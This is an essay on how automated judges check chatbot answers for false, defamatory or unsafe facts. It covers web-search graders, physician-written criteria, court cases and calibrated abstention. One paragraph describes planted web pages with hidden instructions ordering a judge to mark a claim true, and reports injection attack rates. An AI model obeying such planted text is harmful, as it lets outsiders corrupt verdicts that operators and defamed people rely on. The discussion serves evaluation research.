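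SAFE receives only the snippets that appear in Google's results. A snippet may omit the table or footnote that proves a true claim, in which case the judge marks the claim as unsupported. A snippet can also make a false claim look true. For example, if the auditor's report says there was "no evidence of an undisclosed interest by the head of roads", the snippet might begin at "undisclosed interest".

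Fan and colleagues built a judge that runs up to five rounds of search for each claim, typically opening up to two web pages and one PDF per round. It stops when a language model rates the evidence as sufficient. It then keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total, and sends cases it can't resolve to a model that searches more freely.

To test it, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions, which took them around ten hours. They judged whether each cited source was genuine and whether it supported the claim. The automated judges agreed with the students' consensus as follows:

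| Comparison | Source is genuine | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge, with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The judge that reads full pages did six percentage points better than SAFE at deciding whether a source supports a claim. In a sample this small, that is a difference of about seven claims, so the ranking could change with a larger sample. All three judges were much better at confirming that a source exists than at checking its contents.

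### OpenAI's web-browsing graders

OpenAI uses judges with web access to measure how often its models get facts wrong. For GPT-5, a grader extracted the factual claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use and looked for major and minor errors. People independently assessed the same claims and agreed with the grader on 75% of them.

When OpenAI inspected the disagreements between the grader and the people, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors. This is plausible, because checking a long list of claims is tedious and people miss things. But OpenAI was reviewing its own grader and did not report how often each side was right. The people also assessed only the claims the grader had extracted, so this check could not reveal false claims the grader had failed to extract.

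A disagreement rate of 25% is large compared with the error rates the grader was measuring. OpenAI's chart shows errors in 4.5% of claims by gpt-5-thinking and 12.9% of claims by the older GPT-4o. The difference between the models is more reliable than either figure if the grader makes similar mistakes on both.

OpenAI used a different grader for two public sets of questions, and the 75% figure does not apply to it. This grader, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, listed the claims in each response, then checked them in batches of ten, with at most three web searches per claim. It could label a claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI also instructed it to leave out statements made in fiction, as a defamation judge would need to do.

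Later tests have changed the prompts more than the method. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI again used a grader with web access on prompts typical of ChatGPT, and warned that the models detecting errors "may make errors themselves". For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it used conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The second figure is more relevant to defamation, since one false accusation is enough to defame someone.

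OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a measure of whether the new model repeats an error that a user reported. The user's report points the grader to an error it might not have found by searching. OpenAI does not report a new comparison between its grader and people in the factuality sections for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Where search helps and where it hurts

Giving a judge a search tool doesn't always improve its verdicts. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested judges that chose the better of two responses. Their system first asked a language model whether web search or running code would help. If neither would, it used an ordinary judge.

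For long factual answers, the researchers generated pairs of responses and inserted errors into one of each pair. A GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt chose the response without the inserted errors 63% of the time, and adding a fact-checking tool based on SAFE raised this to 81%. But a more elaborate prompt, which had the judge write its own answer first, reached 78% without any search, and adding the tool raised that only to 80%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from getting the judge to use information from its training data. That would not help with an obscure county contract, which probably wasn't in that data.

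Running code helped more. On difficult programming problems, judges without tools chose the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Letting one judge run the programs raised its accuracy from 38% to 72%. Running a program directly tests whether it works, whereas a search finds only what someone has written about a fact. But on one set of hard mathematics problems, the judge with the elaborate prompt beat every version with tools, and on simple programming tasks, tools reduced agreement with the correct answers by up to 9%.

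Findeis and colleagues examined 30 wrong decisions by the system and found that it had chosen the wrong tool in nine. It sometimes checked facts when it should have preferred a refusal on safety grounds. Accurate instructions for making a bomb are still dangerous, so a judge should look up facts only when the definition of the harm depends on them.

Search can also make a good answer worse. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared models' answers to 500 questions with and without web search. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the answers that had been weak or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that had been good. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without search and 0.86 when it searched every time. It would have scored 0.94 with the better of the two options for each question, but scored only 0.85 when it decided whether to search. The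 study tested models on answering questions rather than judging responses, but a judge faces the same choice about when its own knowledge is enough.

Cost is a weak objection to looking facts up when the judge is grading a benchmark. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 in search fees to judge ten responses. At that rate, checking AILuminate's 3,000 responses in the three fact-dependent categories would cost about $33 per chatbot, plus the cost of running the judge. Having people check them would take 250 hours.

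Delay matters more in live moderation. The ten responses contained about 12 claims each, so five rounds of search per claim could mean 60 rounds before a user saw an answer. To reduce the wait, an operator could use a small guard model to flag accusations, personal details and assurances of safety, and run searches only on those. The guard model would only have to pick out the claims that need checking, without judging whether they are true.

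### Support from unreliable sources

A page that a judge finds by searching may be wrong, just as a supplied document may be. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on the language model to judge the pages it finds.

Judges are fairly good at comparing a claim with a source, but they differ in strictness. In their main audit, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had three models judge 11,943 pairs of claims and videos. The judges agreed with human labels on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims, depending on the judge and the human labeler. They marked between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims as unsupported, depending on the judge and the topic. GPT-5.2, the strictest, mostly flagged claims for overstating what the video said, while the other two mostly flagged details that did not appear in the video. For every judge, a minority of the flagged claims contradicted the video outright.

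The dispute over overstatement matters for defamation. If a newspaper reports that police are investigating Velnick and a chatbot writes that she took a bribe, a lenient judge might treat the article as support for the chatbot's claim.

Source quality needs a separate check. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search and evaluated 761,495 of the resulting citations. A language model grader, whose labels agreed well with those of human annotators, found that 30.6% of citations misrepresented the source and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The two problems often occurred separately. GPT-5 misrepresented the source in 42.3% of its citations but chose an unsuitable one in only 8.0%, while Claude Haiku misrepresented the source in 12.3% and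 chose an unsuitable one in 30.1%.

An unsuitable source can still give correct information. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs. Seo and colleagues rated whether a type of source is appropriate for a topic, not whether a particular page is correct.

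A better model may not find better sources. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for the standard model, but the two models' shares of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. Differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability. If judges behave similarly, a stronger judge that uses the same search engine will read the same poor pages more accurately. An operator could restrict the judge to court records, official registers and established news outlets, but the judge would then leave more claims undecided.

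Counting pages does not solve the problem either. If five pages each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a fact, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If four of them copied the fifth, the chance is still 10%. A judge should trace reports back to their origin and count a report and its copies as one source. This especially matters for accusations, because anyone with a grudge against Velnick can publish the same lie on five websites. A chatbot's own false accusation can also become a source if users post it online.

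Someone might also plant a page containing hidden instructions, such as an order to mark a claim as true. Models have become better at resisting such attacks. The security company Gray Swan tested models with 1,810 attacks hidden in material they read while working. OpenAI reports that the estimated success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. These attacks tried to make the models take harmful actions, not change a grade. An ordinary false article may be harder to resist because it contains no suspicious instructions.

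Recent events cause a different error. If Velnick resigns on Monday and the search engine still returns last month's staff page on Friday, a careless judge will mark a true report of her resignation as contradicted. A judge should compare the dates and not count the old page as evidence about Monday. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave their judges each video's upload date and a separate label for claims about later events.

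Records can also disappear. Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages no longer available. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address the government had shut down months earlier. Saving a dated copy of the evidence with each verdict would let someone check the verdict later, even if the original page changes or disappears.

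## The view that people with access to the facts should decide

Some of the facts that determine whether something counts as a harm are never published where a grader can search for them. An election clerk knows that a polling station flooded this morning, and a patient knows which tablets she took with breakfast. Other facts don't exist until an institution decides them. Only a court can convict a councillor of bribery, however many people call him corrupt online. On this view, no model should settle such facts alone.

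Another argument for this view is accountability. A court hears both sides, gives reasons and usually allows an appeal. An examiner or election official answers to someone for a mistake. If an automated judge wrongly treats a councillor as corrupt, the councillor gets no hearing and probably never learns that the judge graded the accusation.

People who know the facts can contribute them at several points. Experts can write the facts into the grader's instructions or grade responses themselves. Courts can make findings that the grader relies on, and a person described in a response can report that it is wrong.

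### Experts write the grading criteria

Experts can write down general facts in advance, as they did for HealthBench, a test of chatbots in health conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 medical specialties wrote separate grading criteria for each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* gives totals of 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria.

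Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An automated judge, GPT-4.1, checks whether the response meets each one, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. A physician might assign 8 points for stating the usual limit of four grams a day, and 5 for warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The criterion states the limit, so the judge doesn't have to supply it. A response that gives the limit but omits the warning scores 8 out of 13, or 62%.

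Criteria from experts seem worth having. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that *RubricBench* found judges about 27% more accurate with expert criteria than with model-written criteria.

To test GPT-4.1 as a judge, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 widely used criteria to sample responses and compared their verdicts with the model's. It measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, while the physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme.

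That is a fairly low bar. Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% (0.77² + 0.23²).

Some of the disagreement came from missing facts. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was that medicine had no settled answer. A physician who can't tell whether a patient is pregnant is in much the same position as a judge that can't tell whether a councillor took a bribe. Still, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not account for most of the rest.

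The comparison also included few factual criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the criteria, and about 70% concerned what a good response should do. Agreement on whether a response suitably urged someone to seek emergency care is weak evidence of whether the judge would notice a wrong dose.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether HealthBench's scoring detects wrong doses and 12 other kinds of clinical error. They took a model's responses to 500 HealthBench questions, had another model insert one error into a copy of each, and scored both versions against the physicians' criteria. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they found that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the two versions most often received the same score. Counting a tie as half, the original scored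 higher at a rate of 0.599, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, did worse. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that its 525 cases are based on clinicians' own questions, and according to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each. But it averages about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, and Farrow and colleagues found that its scores separated the two versions hardly better than chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access. With so few criteria, that result is weak evidence about errors in the rest of each response.

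Criteria work when they name the fact that is wrong. In a separate experiment with correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest pairs, their measure fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can list every possible error in advance. The paracetamol response still scores 62% if it adds the false claim that ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy.

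Searching can catch some of these errors. Farrow and colleagues ran a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs with tied scores. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original responses, but the researchers did not establish how many of those flags were correct.

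Expert criteria may also apply only in some places. *ClinConsensus* (2026) presents a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench, with 2,500 cases and 30 physician-curated criteria for each, partly because HealthBench does not cover China's clinical guidelines. Defamation is much harder to cover, because no one can write criteria for every accusation a chatbot might invent about every councillor.

### Experts grade the answers

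When the facts are local, experts can grade the responses themselves. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes a January 2024 test with more than 40 election officials, researchers and journalists. Teams of two to six rated five models' answers to questions a voter might ask, such as where to vote in a particular zip code. The organisers chose places the raters knew, and teams could appoint a fact-checker to research the claims.

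Team majorities rated half of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* gives an example from Nevada, which has allowed voters to register on election day since 2019. Four of the five chatbots wrongly gave a registration deadline weeks before election day. Nevada's Secretary of State was among the testers. A rater from elsewhere could easily have rated those answers accurate, since many states do have early deadlines.

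Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the scores are out of date, but one detail of the method is still useful. On one team only the election officials voted, apparently because the others felt they didn't know enough to judge. A typical labelling job doesn't let raters abstain, so the same people would have had to guess.

The work was slow. More than 40 people spent up to a day on 130 answers. At that pace, the same group would need about 23 days per chatbot for AILuminate's 3,000 responses in fact-dependent categories. They would have to repeat the work for each new model, whereas physicians can write a criterion once and a judge can apply it to any number of models.

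A cheaper option is to give an automated judge the experts' marking scheme. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The written part required them to draft a judgment. The official examiners graded the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

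| Model | Examiners' total, out of 100 | GPT-4o's total, out of 100 | Examiners on legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o on legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models would have passed on GPT-4o's scores, but none passed on the examiners' scores. The widest gap was on legal provisions, where candidates had to cite laws that exist and apply to the case. The examiners found that the models had misapplied some articles and made up others.

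A model answer doesn't fully equip a judge to catch such errors, because it shows which articles a good judgment would cite, but the judge needs the statute to check whether some other article exists. Still, GPT-4o should have caught more than it did, since the correct analysis would at least have exposed the wrong reasoning. The test used only three drafts and a judge that is now old, so it can't show how a current model would do.

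### Platforms and regulators

Platforms have long left disputed facts to courts. In the United States, Google invites people who want a defamatory page removed from its search results to send a court order declaring the content unlawful. An order against the page's author doesn't bind Google, but Google may remove the page from its results voluntarily. Google therefore doesn't have to decide for itself whether an accusation is true, such as a claim that a councillor took a bribe. But false accusations stay in the results when the victim can't afford to sue, and some people have forged court orders to hide accusations that were true.

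Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, expects platforms to decide sooner. In guidance under the Online Safety Act, it tells them to treat content as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. Platforms base this judgement on the information reasonably available to them, which depends partly on their size and on whether people or automated systems make it. The duty concerns criminal offences, so it does not cover ordinary defamation, which is a civil matter.

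An automated judge could borrow Ofcom's standard and flag an accusation when the available information gives good reason to think it false. It could then reach a verdict without waiting years for a court. But the verdict would depend on what information the judge could obtain, and a judge with only the text would have no more information than before.

### What courts decide besides falsity

A court's finding is among the best records a judge could consult, but a defamation case depends on more than whether the statement was false. In the United States, a plaintiff generally must show that the defendant communicated a false claim of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm, though courts presume harm for some serious accusations. A public figure must also show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

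Mark Walters lost his suit against OpenAI in May 2025 even though ChatGPT's embezzlement accusation was false, partly because the court held that he had not shown fault and could not recover damages. The same output violates Meta's definition of defamation because it was verifiably false and likely to injure his reputation. A grader that treated OpenAI's victory as evidence that the output was acceptable would wrongly label it safe.

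The other prominent suits had reached very different stages at last report:

| Suit | Latest reported step | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Ruling in January 2026 | Google tried too late to move the case to federal court |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Starbuck dropped the suit | Nothing about the statement |
| Starbuck v. Google | Ruling in July 2026 | The suit can proceed |
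| Keene v. Google | Amended complaint in October 2026 | Part of the suit can proceed |
| German publishers v. Google | Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal | Google is liable for the AI-written statements |

Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence of harm that Walters lacked. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts after Google searches returned a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, argues that such losses make the case considerably stronger. Court records could settle fairly quickly whether the claim was false, but ten months after Wolf River sued, the parties were still arguing over which court should hear the case.

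The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over accusations of serious crimes that he says its chatbot invented. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams let the case go ahead on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions for later. To show fault, Starbuck argues partly that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams declined to dismiss that argument before the parties had exchanged evidence. Her court may therefore have to find out how Google built the model, which someone grading the chatbot's words would not need to know.

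A court can let a suit proceed without finding that the plaintiff is right. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's suit early on, and he still lost.

Courts have also disagreed about warnings. The Georgia court gave weight to ChatGPT's disclaimers, but a court in Munich rejected a similar defence from Google. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, had linked two publishers to dishonest business practices. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the court found Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reports that the judges treated the overview as a statement in its own right that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. *Google to challenge German ruling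 saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that existing general principles of law are ready for technologies such as AI. Those principles may well be adequate for compensating victims, but they are poorly suited to labelling chatbot responses. A plaintiff can lose by failing to prove fault or harm even when the statement was plainly false, and a suit that the plaintiff drops may end without any finding.

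### The person described reports the error

The person a response describes often knows immediately whether it is accurate, even when no record exists. EU data-protection law lets people act on that knowledge. Companies must keep personal data accurate, and people can demand corrections. They can also have the use of disputed data restricted while the company checks it.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could not block it without also blocking other information about him. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely said that he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included his real home town and the correct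 number and sex of his children. A text-only judge might have taken those details as a sign that the story was true.

Reporting a statement as false does not always stop it from being repeated. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes a search that returned much the same answer as before, even after the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports James Keene's as yet unproven claim that AI Overviews kept calling him a convicted criminal serving a life sentence long after he told Google that this was wrong.

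A confirmed report also helps with grading. Once OpenAI knows someone's true date of birth, it can write a criterion that fails any response giving a different date, and a judge can apply that criterion without searching.

Misconduct is much harder to confirm than a date of birth, which a passport settles, because guilty people also deny accusations. Suppose 30% of accusations are false, and the accused report 90% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones as false. Of every 1,000 accusations, they would report 270 false ones and 420 true ones, so a judge that accepted every report would be right only 39% of the time.

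### Raters who cannot check

Having a person decide helps only if that person can find out the relevant fact. AILuminate's three raters see only the text, so they can all accept the same convincing lie.

Raters can therefore agree closely just because they all lack the same fact. Low agreement is hard to interpret too. HealthBench's physicians often disagreed, but they had medical knowledge, and their disagreements at least show which cases need another look.

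Even experts need time to judge reasoning well. The Polish examiners at first found the models' judgments convincing, and saw how poor the reasoning was only when they read more closely. Paying raters a fixed amount per response can discourage close reading. If checking a response takes five minutes and reading it takes 30 seconds, a rater who checks everything earns about a tenth as much per hour as one who never checks. A benchmark's developers could pay raters for the time checking takes and have them record which sources they opened, so that others can tell which labels were checked.

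Few organisations can afford this at scale. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, but OpenAI has an unusually large budget, and health is one of the most popular uses of its product. Most operators would have to reserve human review for cases an automated judge can't settle. In live moderation, people could decide even fewer cases, because a user won't wait a day for an official's answer or a year for a court's.

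Relying on complaints costs less, but many victims never learn what a chatbot said about them. Holmen found out by asking about himself, and Wolf River found out when customers explained why they had cancelled. Complaint counts can therefore be misleading. Suppose two chatbots each make 1,000 false accusations a month. One publishes its answers on search pages, where 5% of victims discover them, and the other answers in private chats, where 0.5% do. If everyone who finds out complains, the first chatbot receives 50 complaints and the second receives five, although both defame people equally often.

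## The view that a judge should be able to give no verdict

If a judge must answer "safe" or "unsafe", the operator can't tell which cases the judge was unable to settle, and so can't reserve human review for them. The judge may label one accusation "safe" because its training data covered the trial and another because it had to guess. If the judge can abstain, the operator can send the second accusation to a search engine, a stronger model or a person.

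Allowing a judge to give no verdict can greatly reduce its error rate. The judge in the earlier example recalled the deciding facts for only 400 of 1,000 accusations, and recalled 40 of those incorrectly. It made 220 errors across all 1,000, or 22%. If it grades only the 400, it makes 40 errors, or 10%, and marks the other 600 as undecided. But this works only if the judge can identify those 400.

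### How selective judging works

The simplest method is to tell the judge that it may answer "unsure", but models have been poor at using that option. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that lacked necessary information, rested on false premises or had no known answer. Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning made models abstain 24% less often on average. A carefully written prompt helped somewhat. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

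In selective judging, the operator, rather than the model, decides when to give no verdict. The judge gives each verdict with a confidence score, such as the probability it assigns to the word "safe". The operator runs the judge on a calibration set, items whose correct verdicts are known, and finds a threshold above which the judge is rarely wrong. On new items, the operator accepts only verdicts that score above the threshold.

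Results for a judge that can abstain should include both its coverage, meaning the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. The operator can make that adjustment at any time by changing a confidence threshold, whereas a model trained to abstain has more or less fixed coverage.

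The operator also needs to know how far to trust the error rate measured on the calibration set. Suppose the judge accepts 59 calibration items and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With 58 items, the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high to support that claim. If the judge makes one mistake, the operator needs 93 accepted items for the same conclusion, and with two mistakes, 124.

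More generally, if the judge makes *k* errors on *n* accepted items, the upper limit on its error rate is the value *R* for which

P(*k* or fewer errors in *n* verdicts, if the error rate is *R*) = δ,

where δ is the risk the operator accepts of drawing a misleadingly easy calibration set. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. The operator chooses a threshold for which *R* is below a target error rate, α. The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted verdicts is no higher than α. It doesn't say that any particular verdict is 95% likely to be right.

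Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one weakens this guarantee, because one of them may pass by luck. A standard solution is to start with the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step, and stop at the first failure.

### Passing uncertain cases to stronger judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which models judge which of two responses is better. A cheap model judges each pair first and passes it to a stronger model if its confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

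Raw confidence scores worked badly because the models overestimated how often people would agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge examples of several annotators' past choices, had it imitate each annotator, and measured how much the imitations agreed. This roughly halved the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy.

In a test on real chatbot conversations, the target was 85% agreement with people. The system gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% it was designed for. GPT-4 Turbo gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. Accepting GPT-4 Turbo's verdict whenever its stated probability was at least 85% covered 95.2% of pairs but met the target in 0.1% of splits.

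This guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, not factual accuracy. The system tended to abstain on pairs that people disagreed about. A well-written false accusation might convince every annotator, and the system would then be unlikely to abstain.

### Searching before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that judges whether answers to factual questions are correct. The judge first gives a verdict from memory. The system measures uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the judge gives to "true" and "false", and accepts the verdict if this is below a first threshold. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, shows the judge the titles and snippets of the top three results, and asks again. It accepts the second verdict if the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains if not.

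They tested four small open models as judges on 2,000 questions from each of four public datasets. NQ-Open and HotpotQA were the hardest, and HotpotQA often requires combining several facts. They split each dataset in half 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, with δ set at 5%. The table gives coverage on answers written by the model Qwen3-8B, first for α = 10% and then for α = 20%:

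| Judge | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ-Open | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39%, 91% | 1%, 100% | 3%, 14% | 4%, 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63%, 100% | 87%, 100% | 2%, 82% | 4%, 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78%, 100% | 89%, 100% | 5%, 81% | 26%, 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61%, 100% | 88%, 100% | 20%, 83% | 30%, 85% |

The smallest judge covered only 14% of the two hardest datasets even when up to 20% of accepted verdicts could be wrong (α = 20%). At α = 5%, no judge covered more than 21% of any dataset. Answers from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, were harder to judge, and the best coverage on HotpotQA at α = 20% fell to 53%. Full coverage doesn't imply high accuracy. Qwen3-8B judged every TriviaQA answer at α = 20% because its 16% error rate was already below the limit.

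Adding the search step raised Qwen3-8B's coverage at α = 20% from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA. The search results probably don't account for all of the gain, because coverage on HotpotQA still reached 57% when the same second prompt was used without them.

The formal guarantee also applies only to two thresholds chosen in advance, but in the main tests Badshah and colleagues searched the calibration data for the pair with the highest coverage. When they corrected for that search, Qwen3-8B's coverage at α = 20% fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, though only from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA. They argue that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items. The average error rate stayed within α in every uncorrected test, which is good evidence that the method works on questions like these. But an operator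 who needs the stated probability to hold has to accept much lower coverage or choose the order of thresholds in advance.

### What the guarantee does not cover

α limits how often the judge disagrees with the calibration labels, so the guarantee inherits any mistakes in those labels. Badshah and colleagues got theirs from a seven-billion-parameter model that compared each answer with a reference answer. Raters who see only the text could mislabel many accusations. If the judge disagrees with 5% of the labels on accepted items and 12% of those labels are wrong, its true error rate could be as high as 17%.

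The guarantee also applies to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 900 verdicts on hate speech, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 on defamation, of which 40% are wrong. That makes 49 errors in 1,000, so the judge meets a 5% target even though its defamation verdicts are nearly useless.

A judge that passes every response can meet a 5% error target if only 2% of responses break the rules. An operator can set a separate target for missed violations of each kind, but that takes many more labels. Showing that the judge misses fewer than 5% of violations requires at least 59 known violations, and at a violation rate of 2%, finding them would require labeling about 2,950 responses.

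New items must also resemble the calibration items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that researchers often build calibration sets to study a judge's mistakes, so the mix of right and wrong answers can differ from the mix in real use. Suppose a judge passes 40% of false accusations and flags 1% of true ones. Its error rate is 4.9% for a chatbot whose accusations are false 10% of the time, but 12.7% for one whose accusations are false 30% of the time.

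Badshah and colleagues say a new judge, task or model under test requires recalibration. For a benchmark like AILuminate, that would mean labelling a new set of responses for each chatbot. In practice, some changes may matter little. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on some chatbots and tested it on others, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, many of the top results had changed, but the error rate stayed within α.

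Larger changes between calibration and use do cause failures. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as a judge does. The researchers calibrated the models on familiar tasks with a 10% error target, then tested them three times in each of nine altered settings. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters used a threshold on its highest probability to decide whether to answer, its error rate exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests. A score that combined several signs of uncertainty reduced this to five. When the researchers removed the correct option, making every answer wrong, their full system still answered about 60% of the time.

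### Confident errors

A threshold can catch only the errors a judge makes with low confidence. One of the judges that Badshah and colleagues tested accepted the claim that Chad's flag is plain green, explaining that it is "indeed a single solid green rectangle". The judge corrected its verdict after seeing search results, but the system searches only when the first verdict is uncertain. If the judge's probability had been as high as its wording suggests, the system would have accepted the mistake without searching.

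*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave confidence scores of 90% to 100%, though their accuracy was well below that. Lowering all the scores by the same rule makes them more realistic but doesn't help to find the errors, because the ranking of the verdicts stays the same. In two of the settings that Saeed and colleagues tested, the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of decisions it was most confident about.

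A second judge often repeats the first judge's mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared general-purpose judges with two cheaper models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that return only probabilities. They took the cheaper models' most confident errors on the grading scales they tested and gave the same items to three general-purpose judges. Those judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on Jev's errors and 86.5% on the Decider's, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent. Sending a cheap model's uncertain items to a general-purpose judge often cut costs by more than half, but this combination beat the best single judge by at most 3.7 percentage points.

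Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks because judges can share the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes these shared errors partly to overlapping training data. If several judges learned the same false story about a councillor, they may all confidently pass a response that repeats it.

### Evidence from safety moderation

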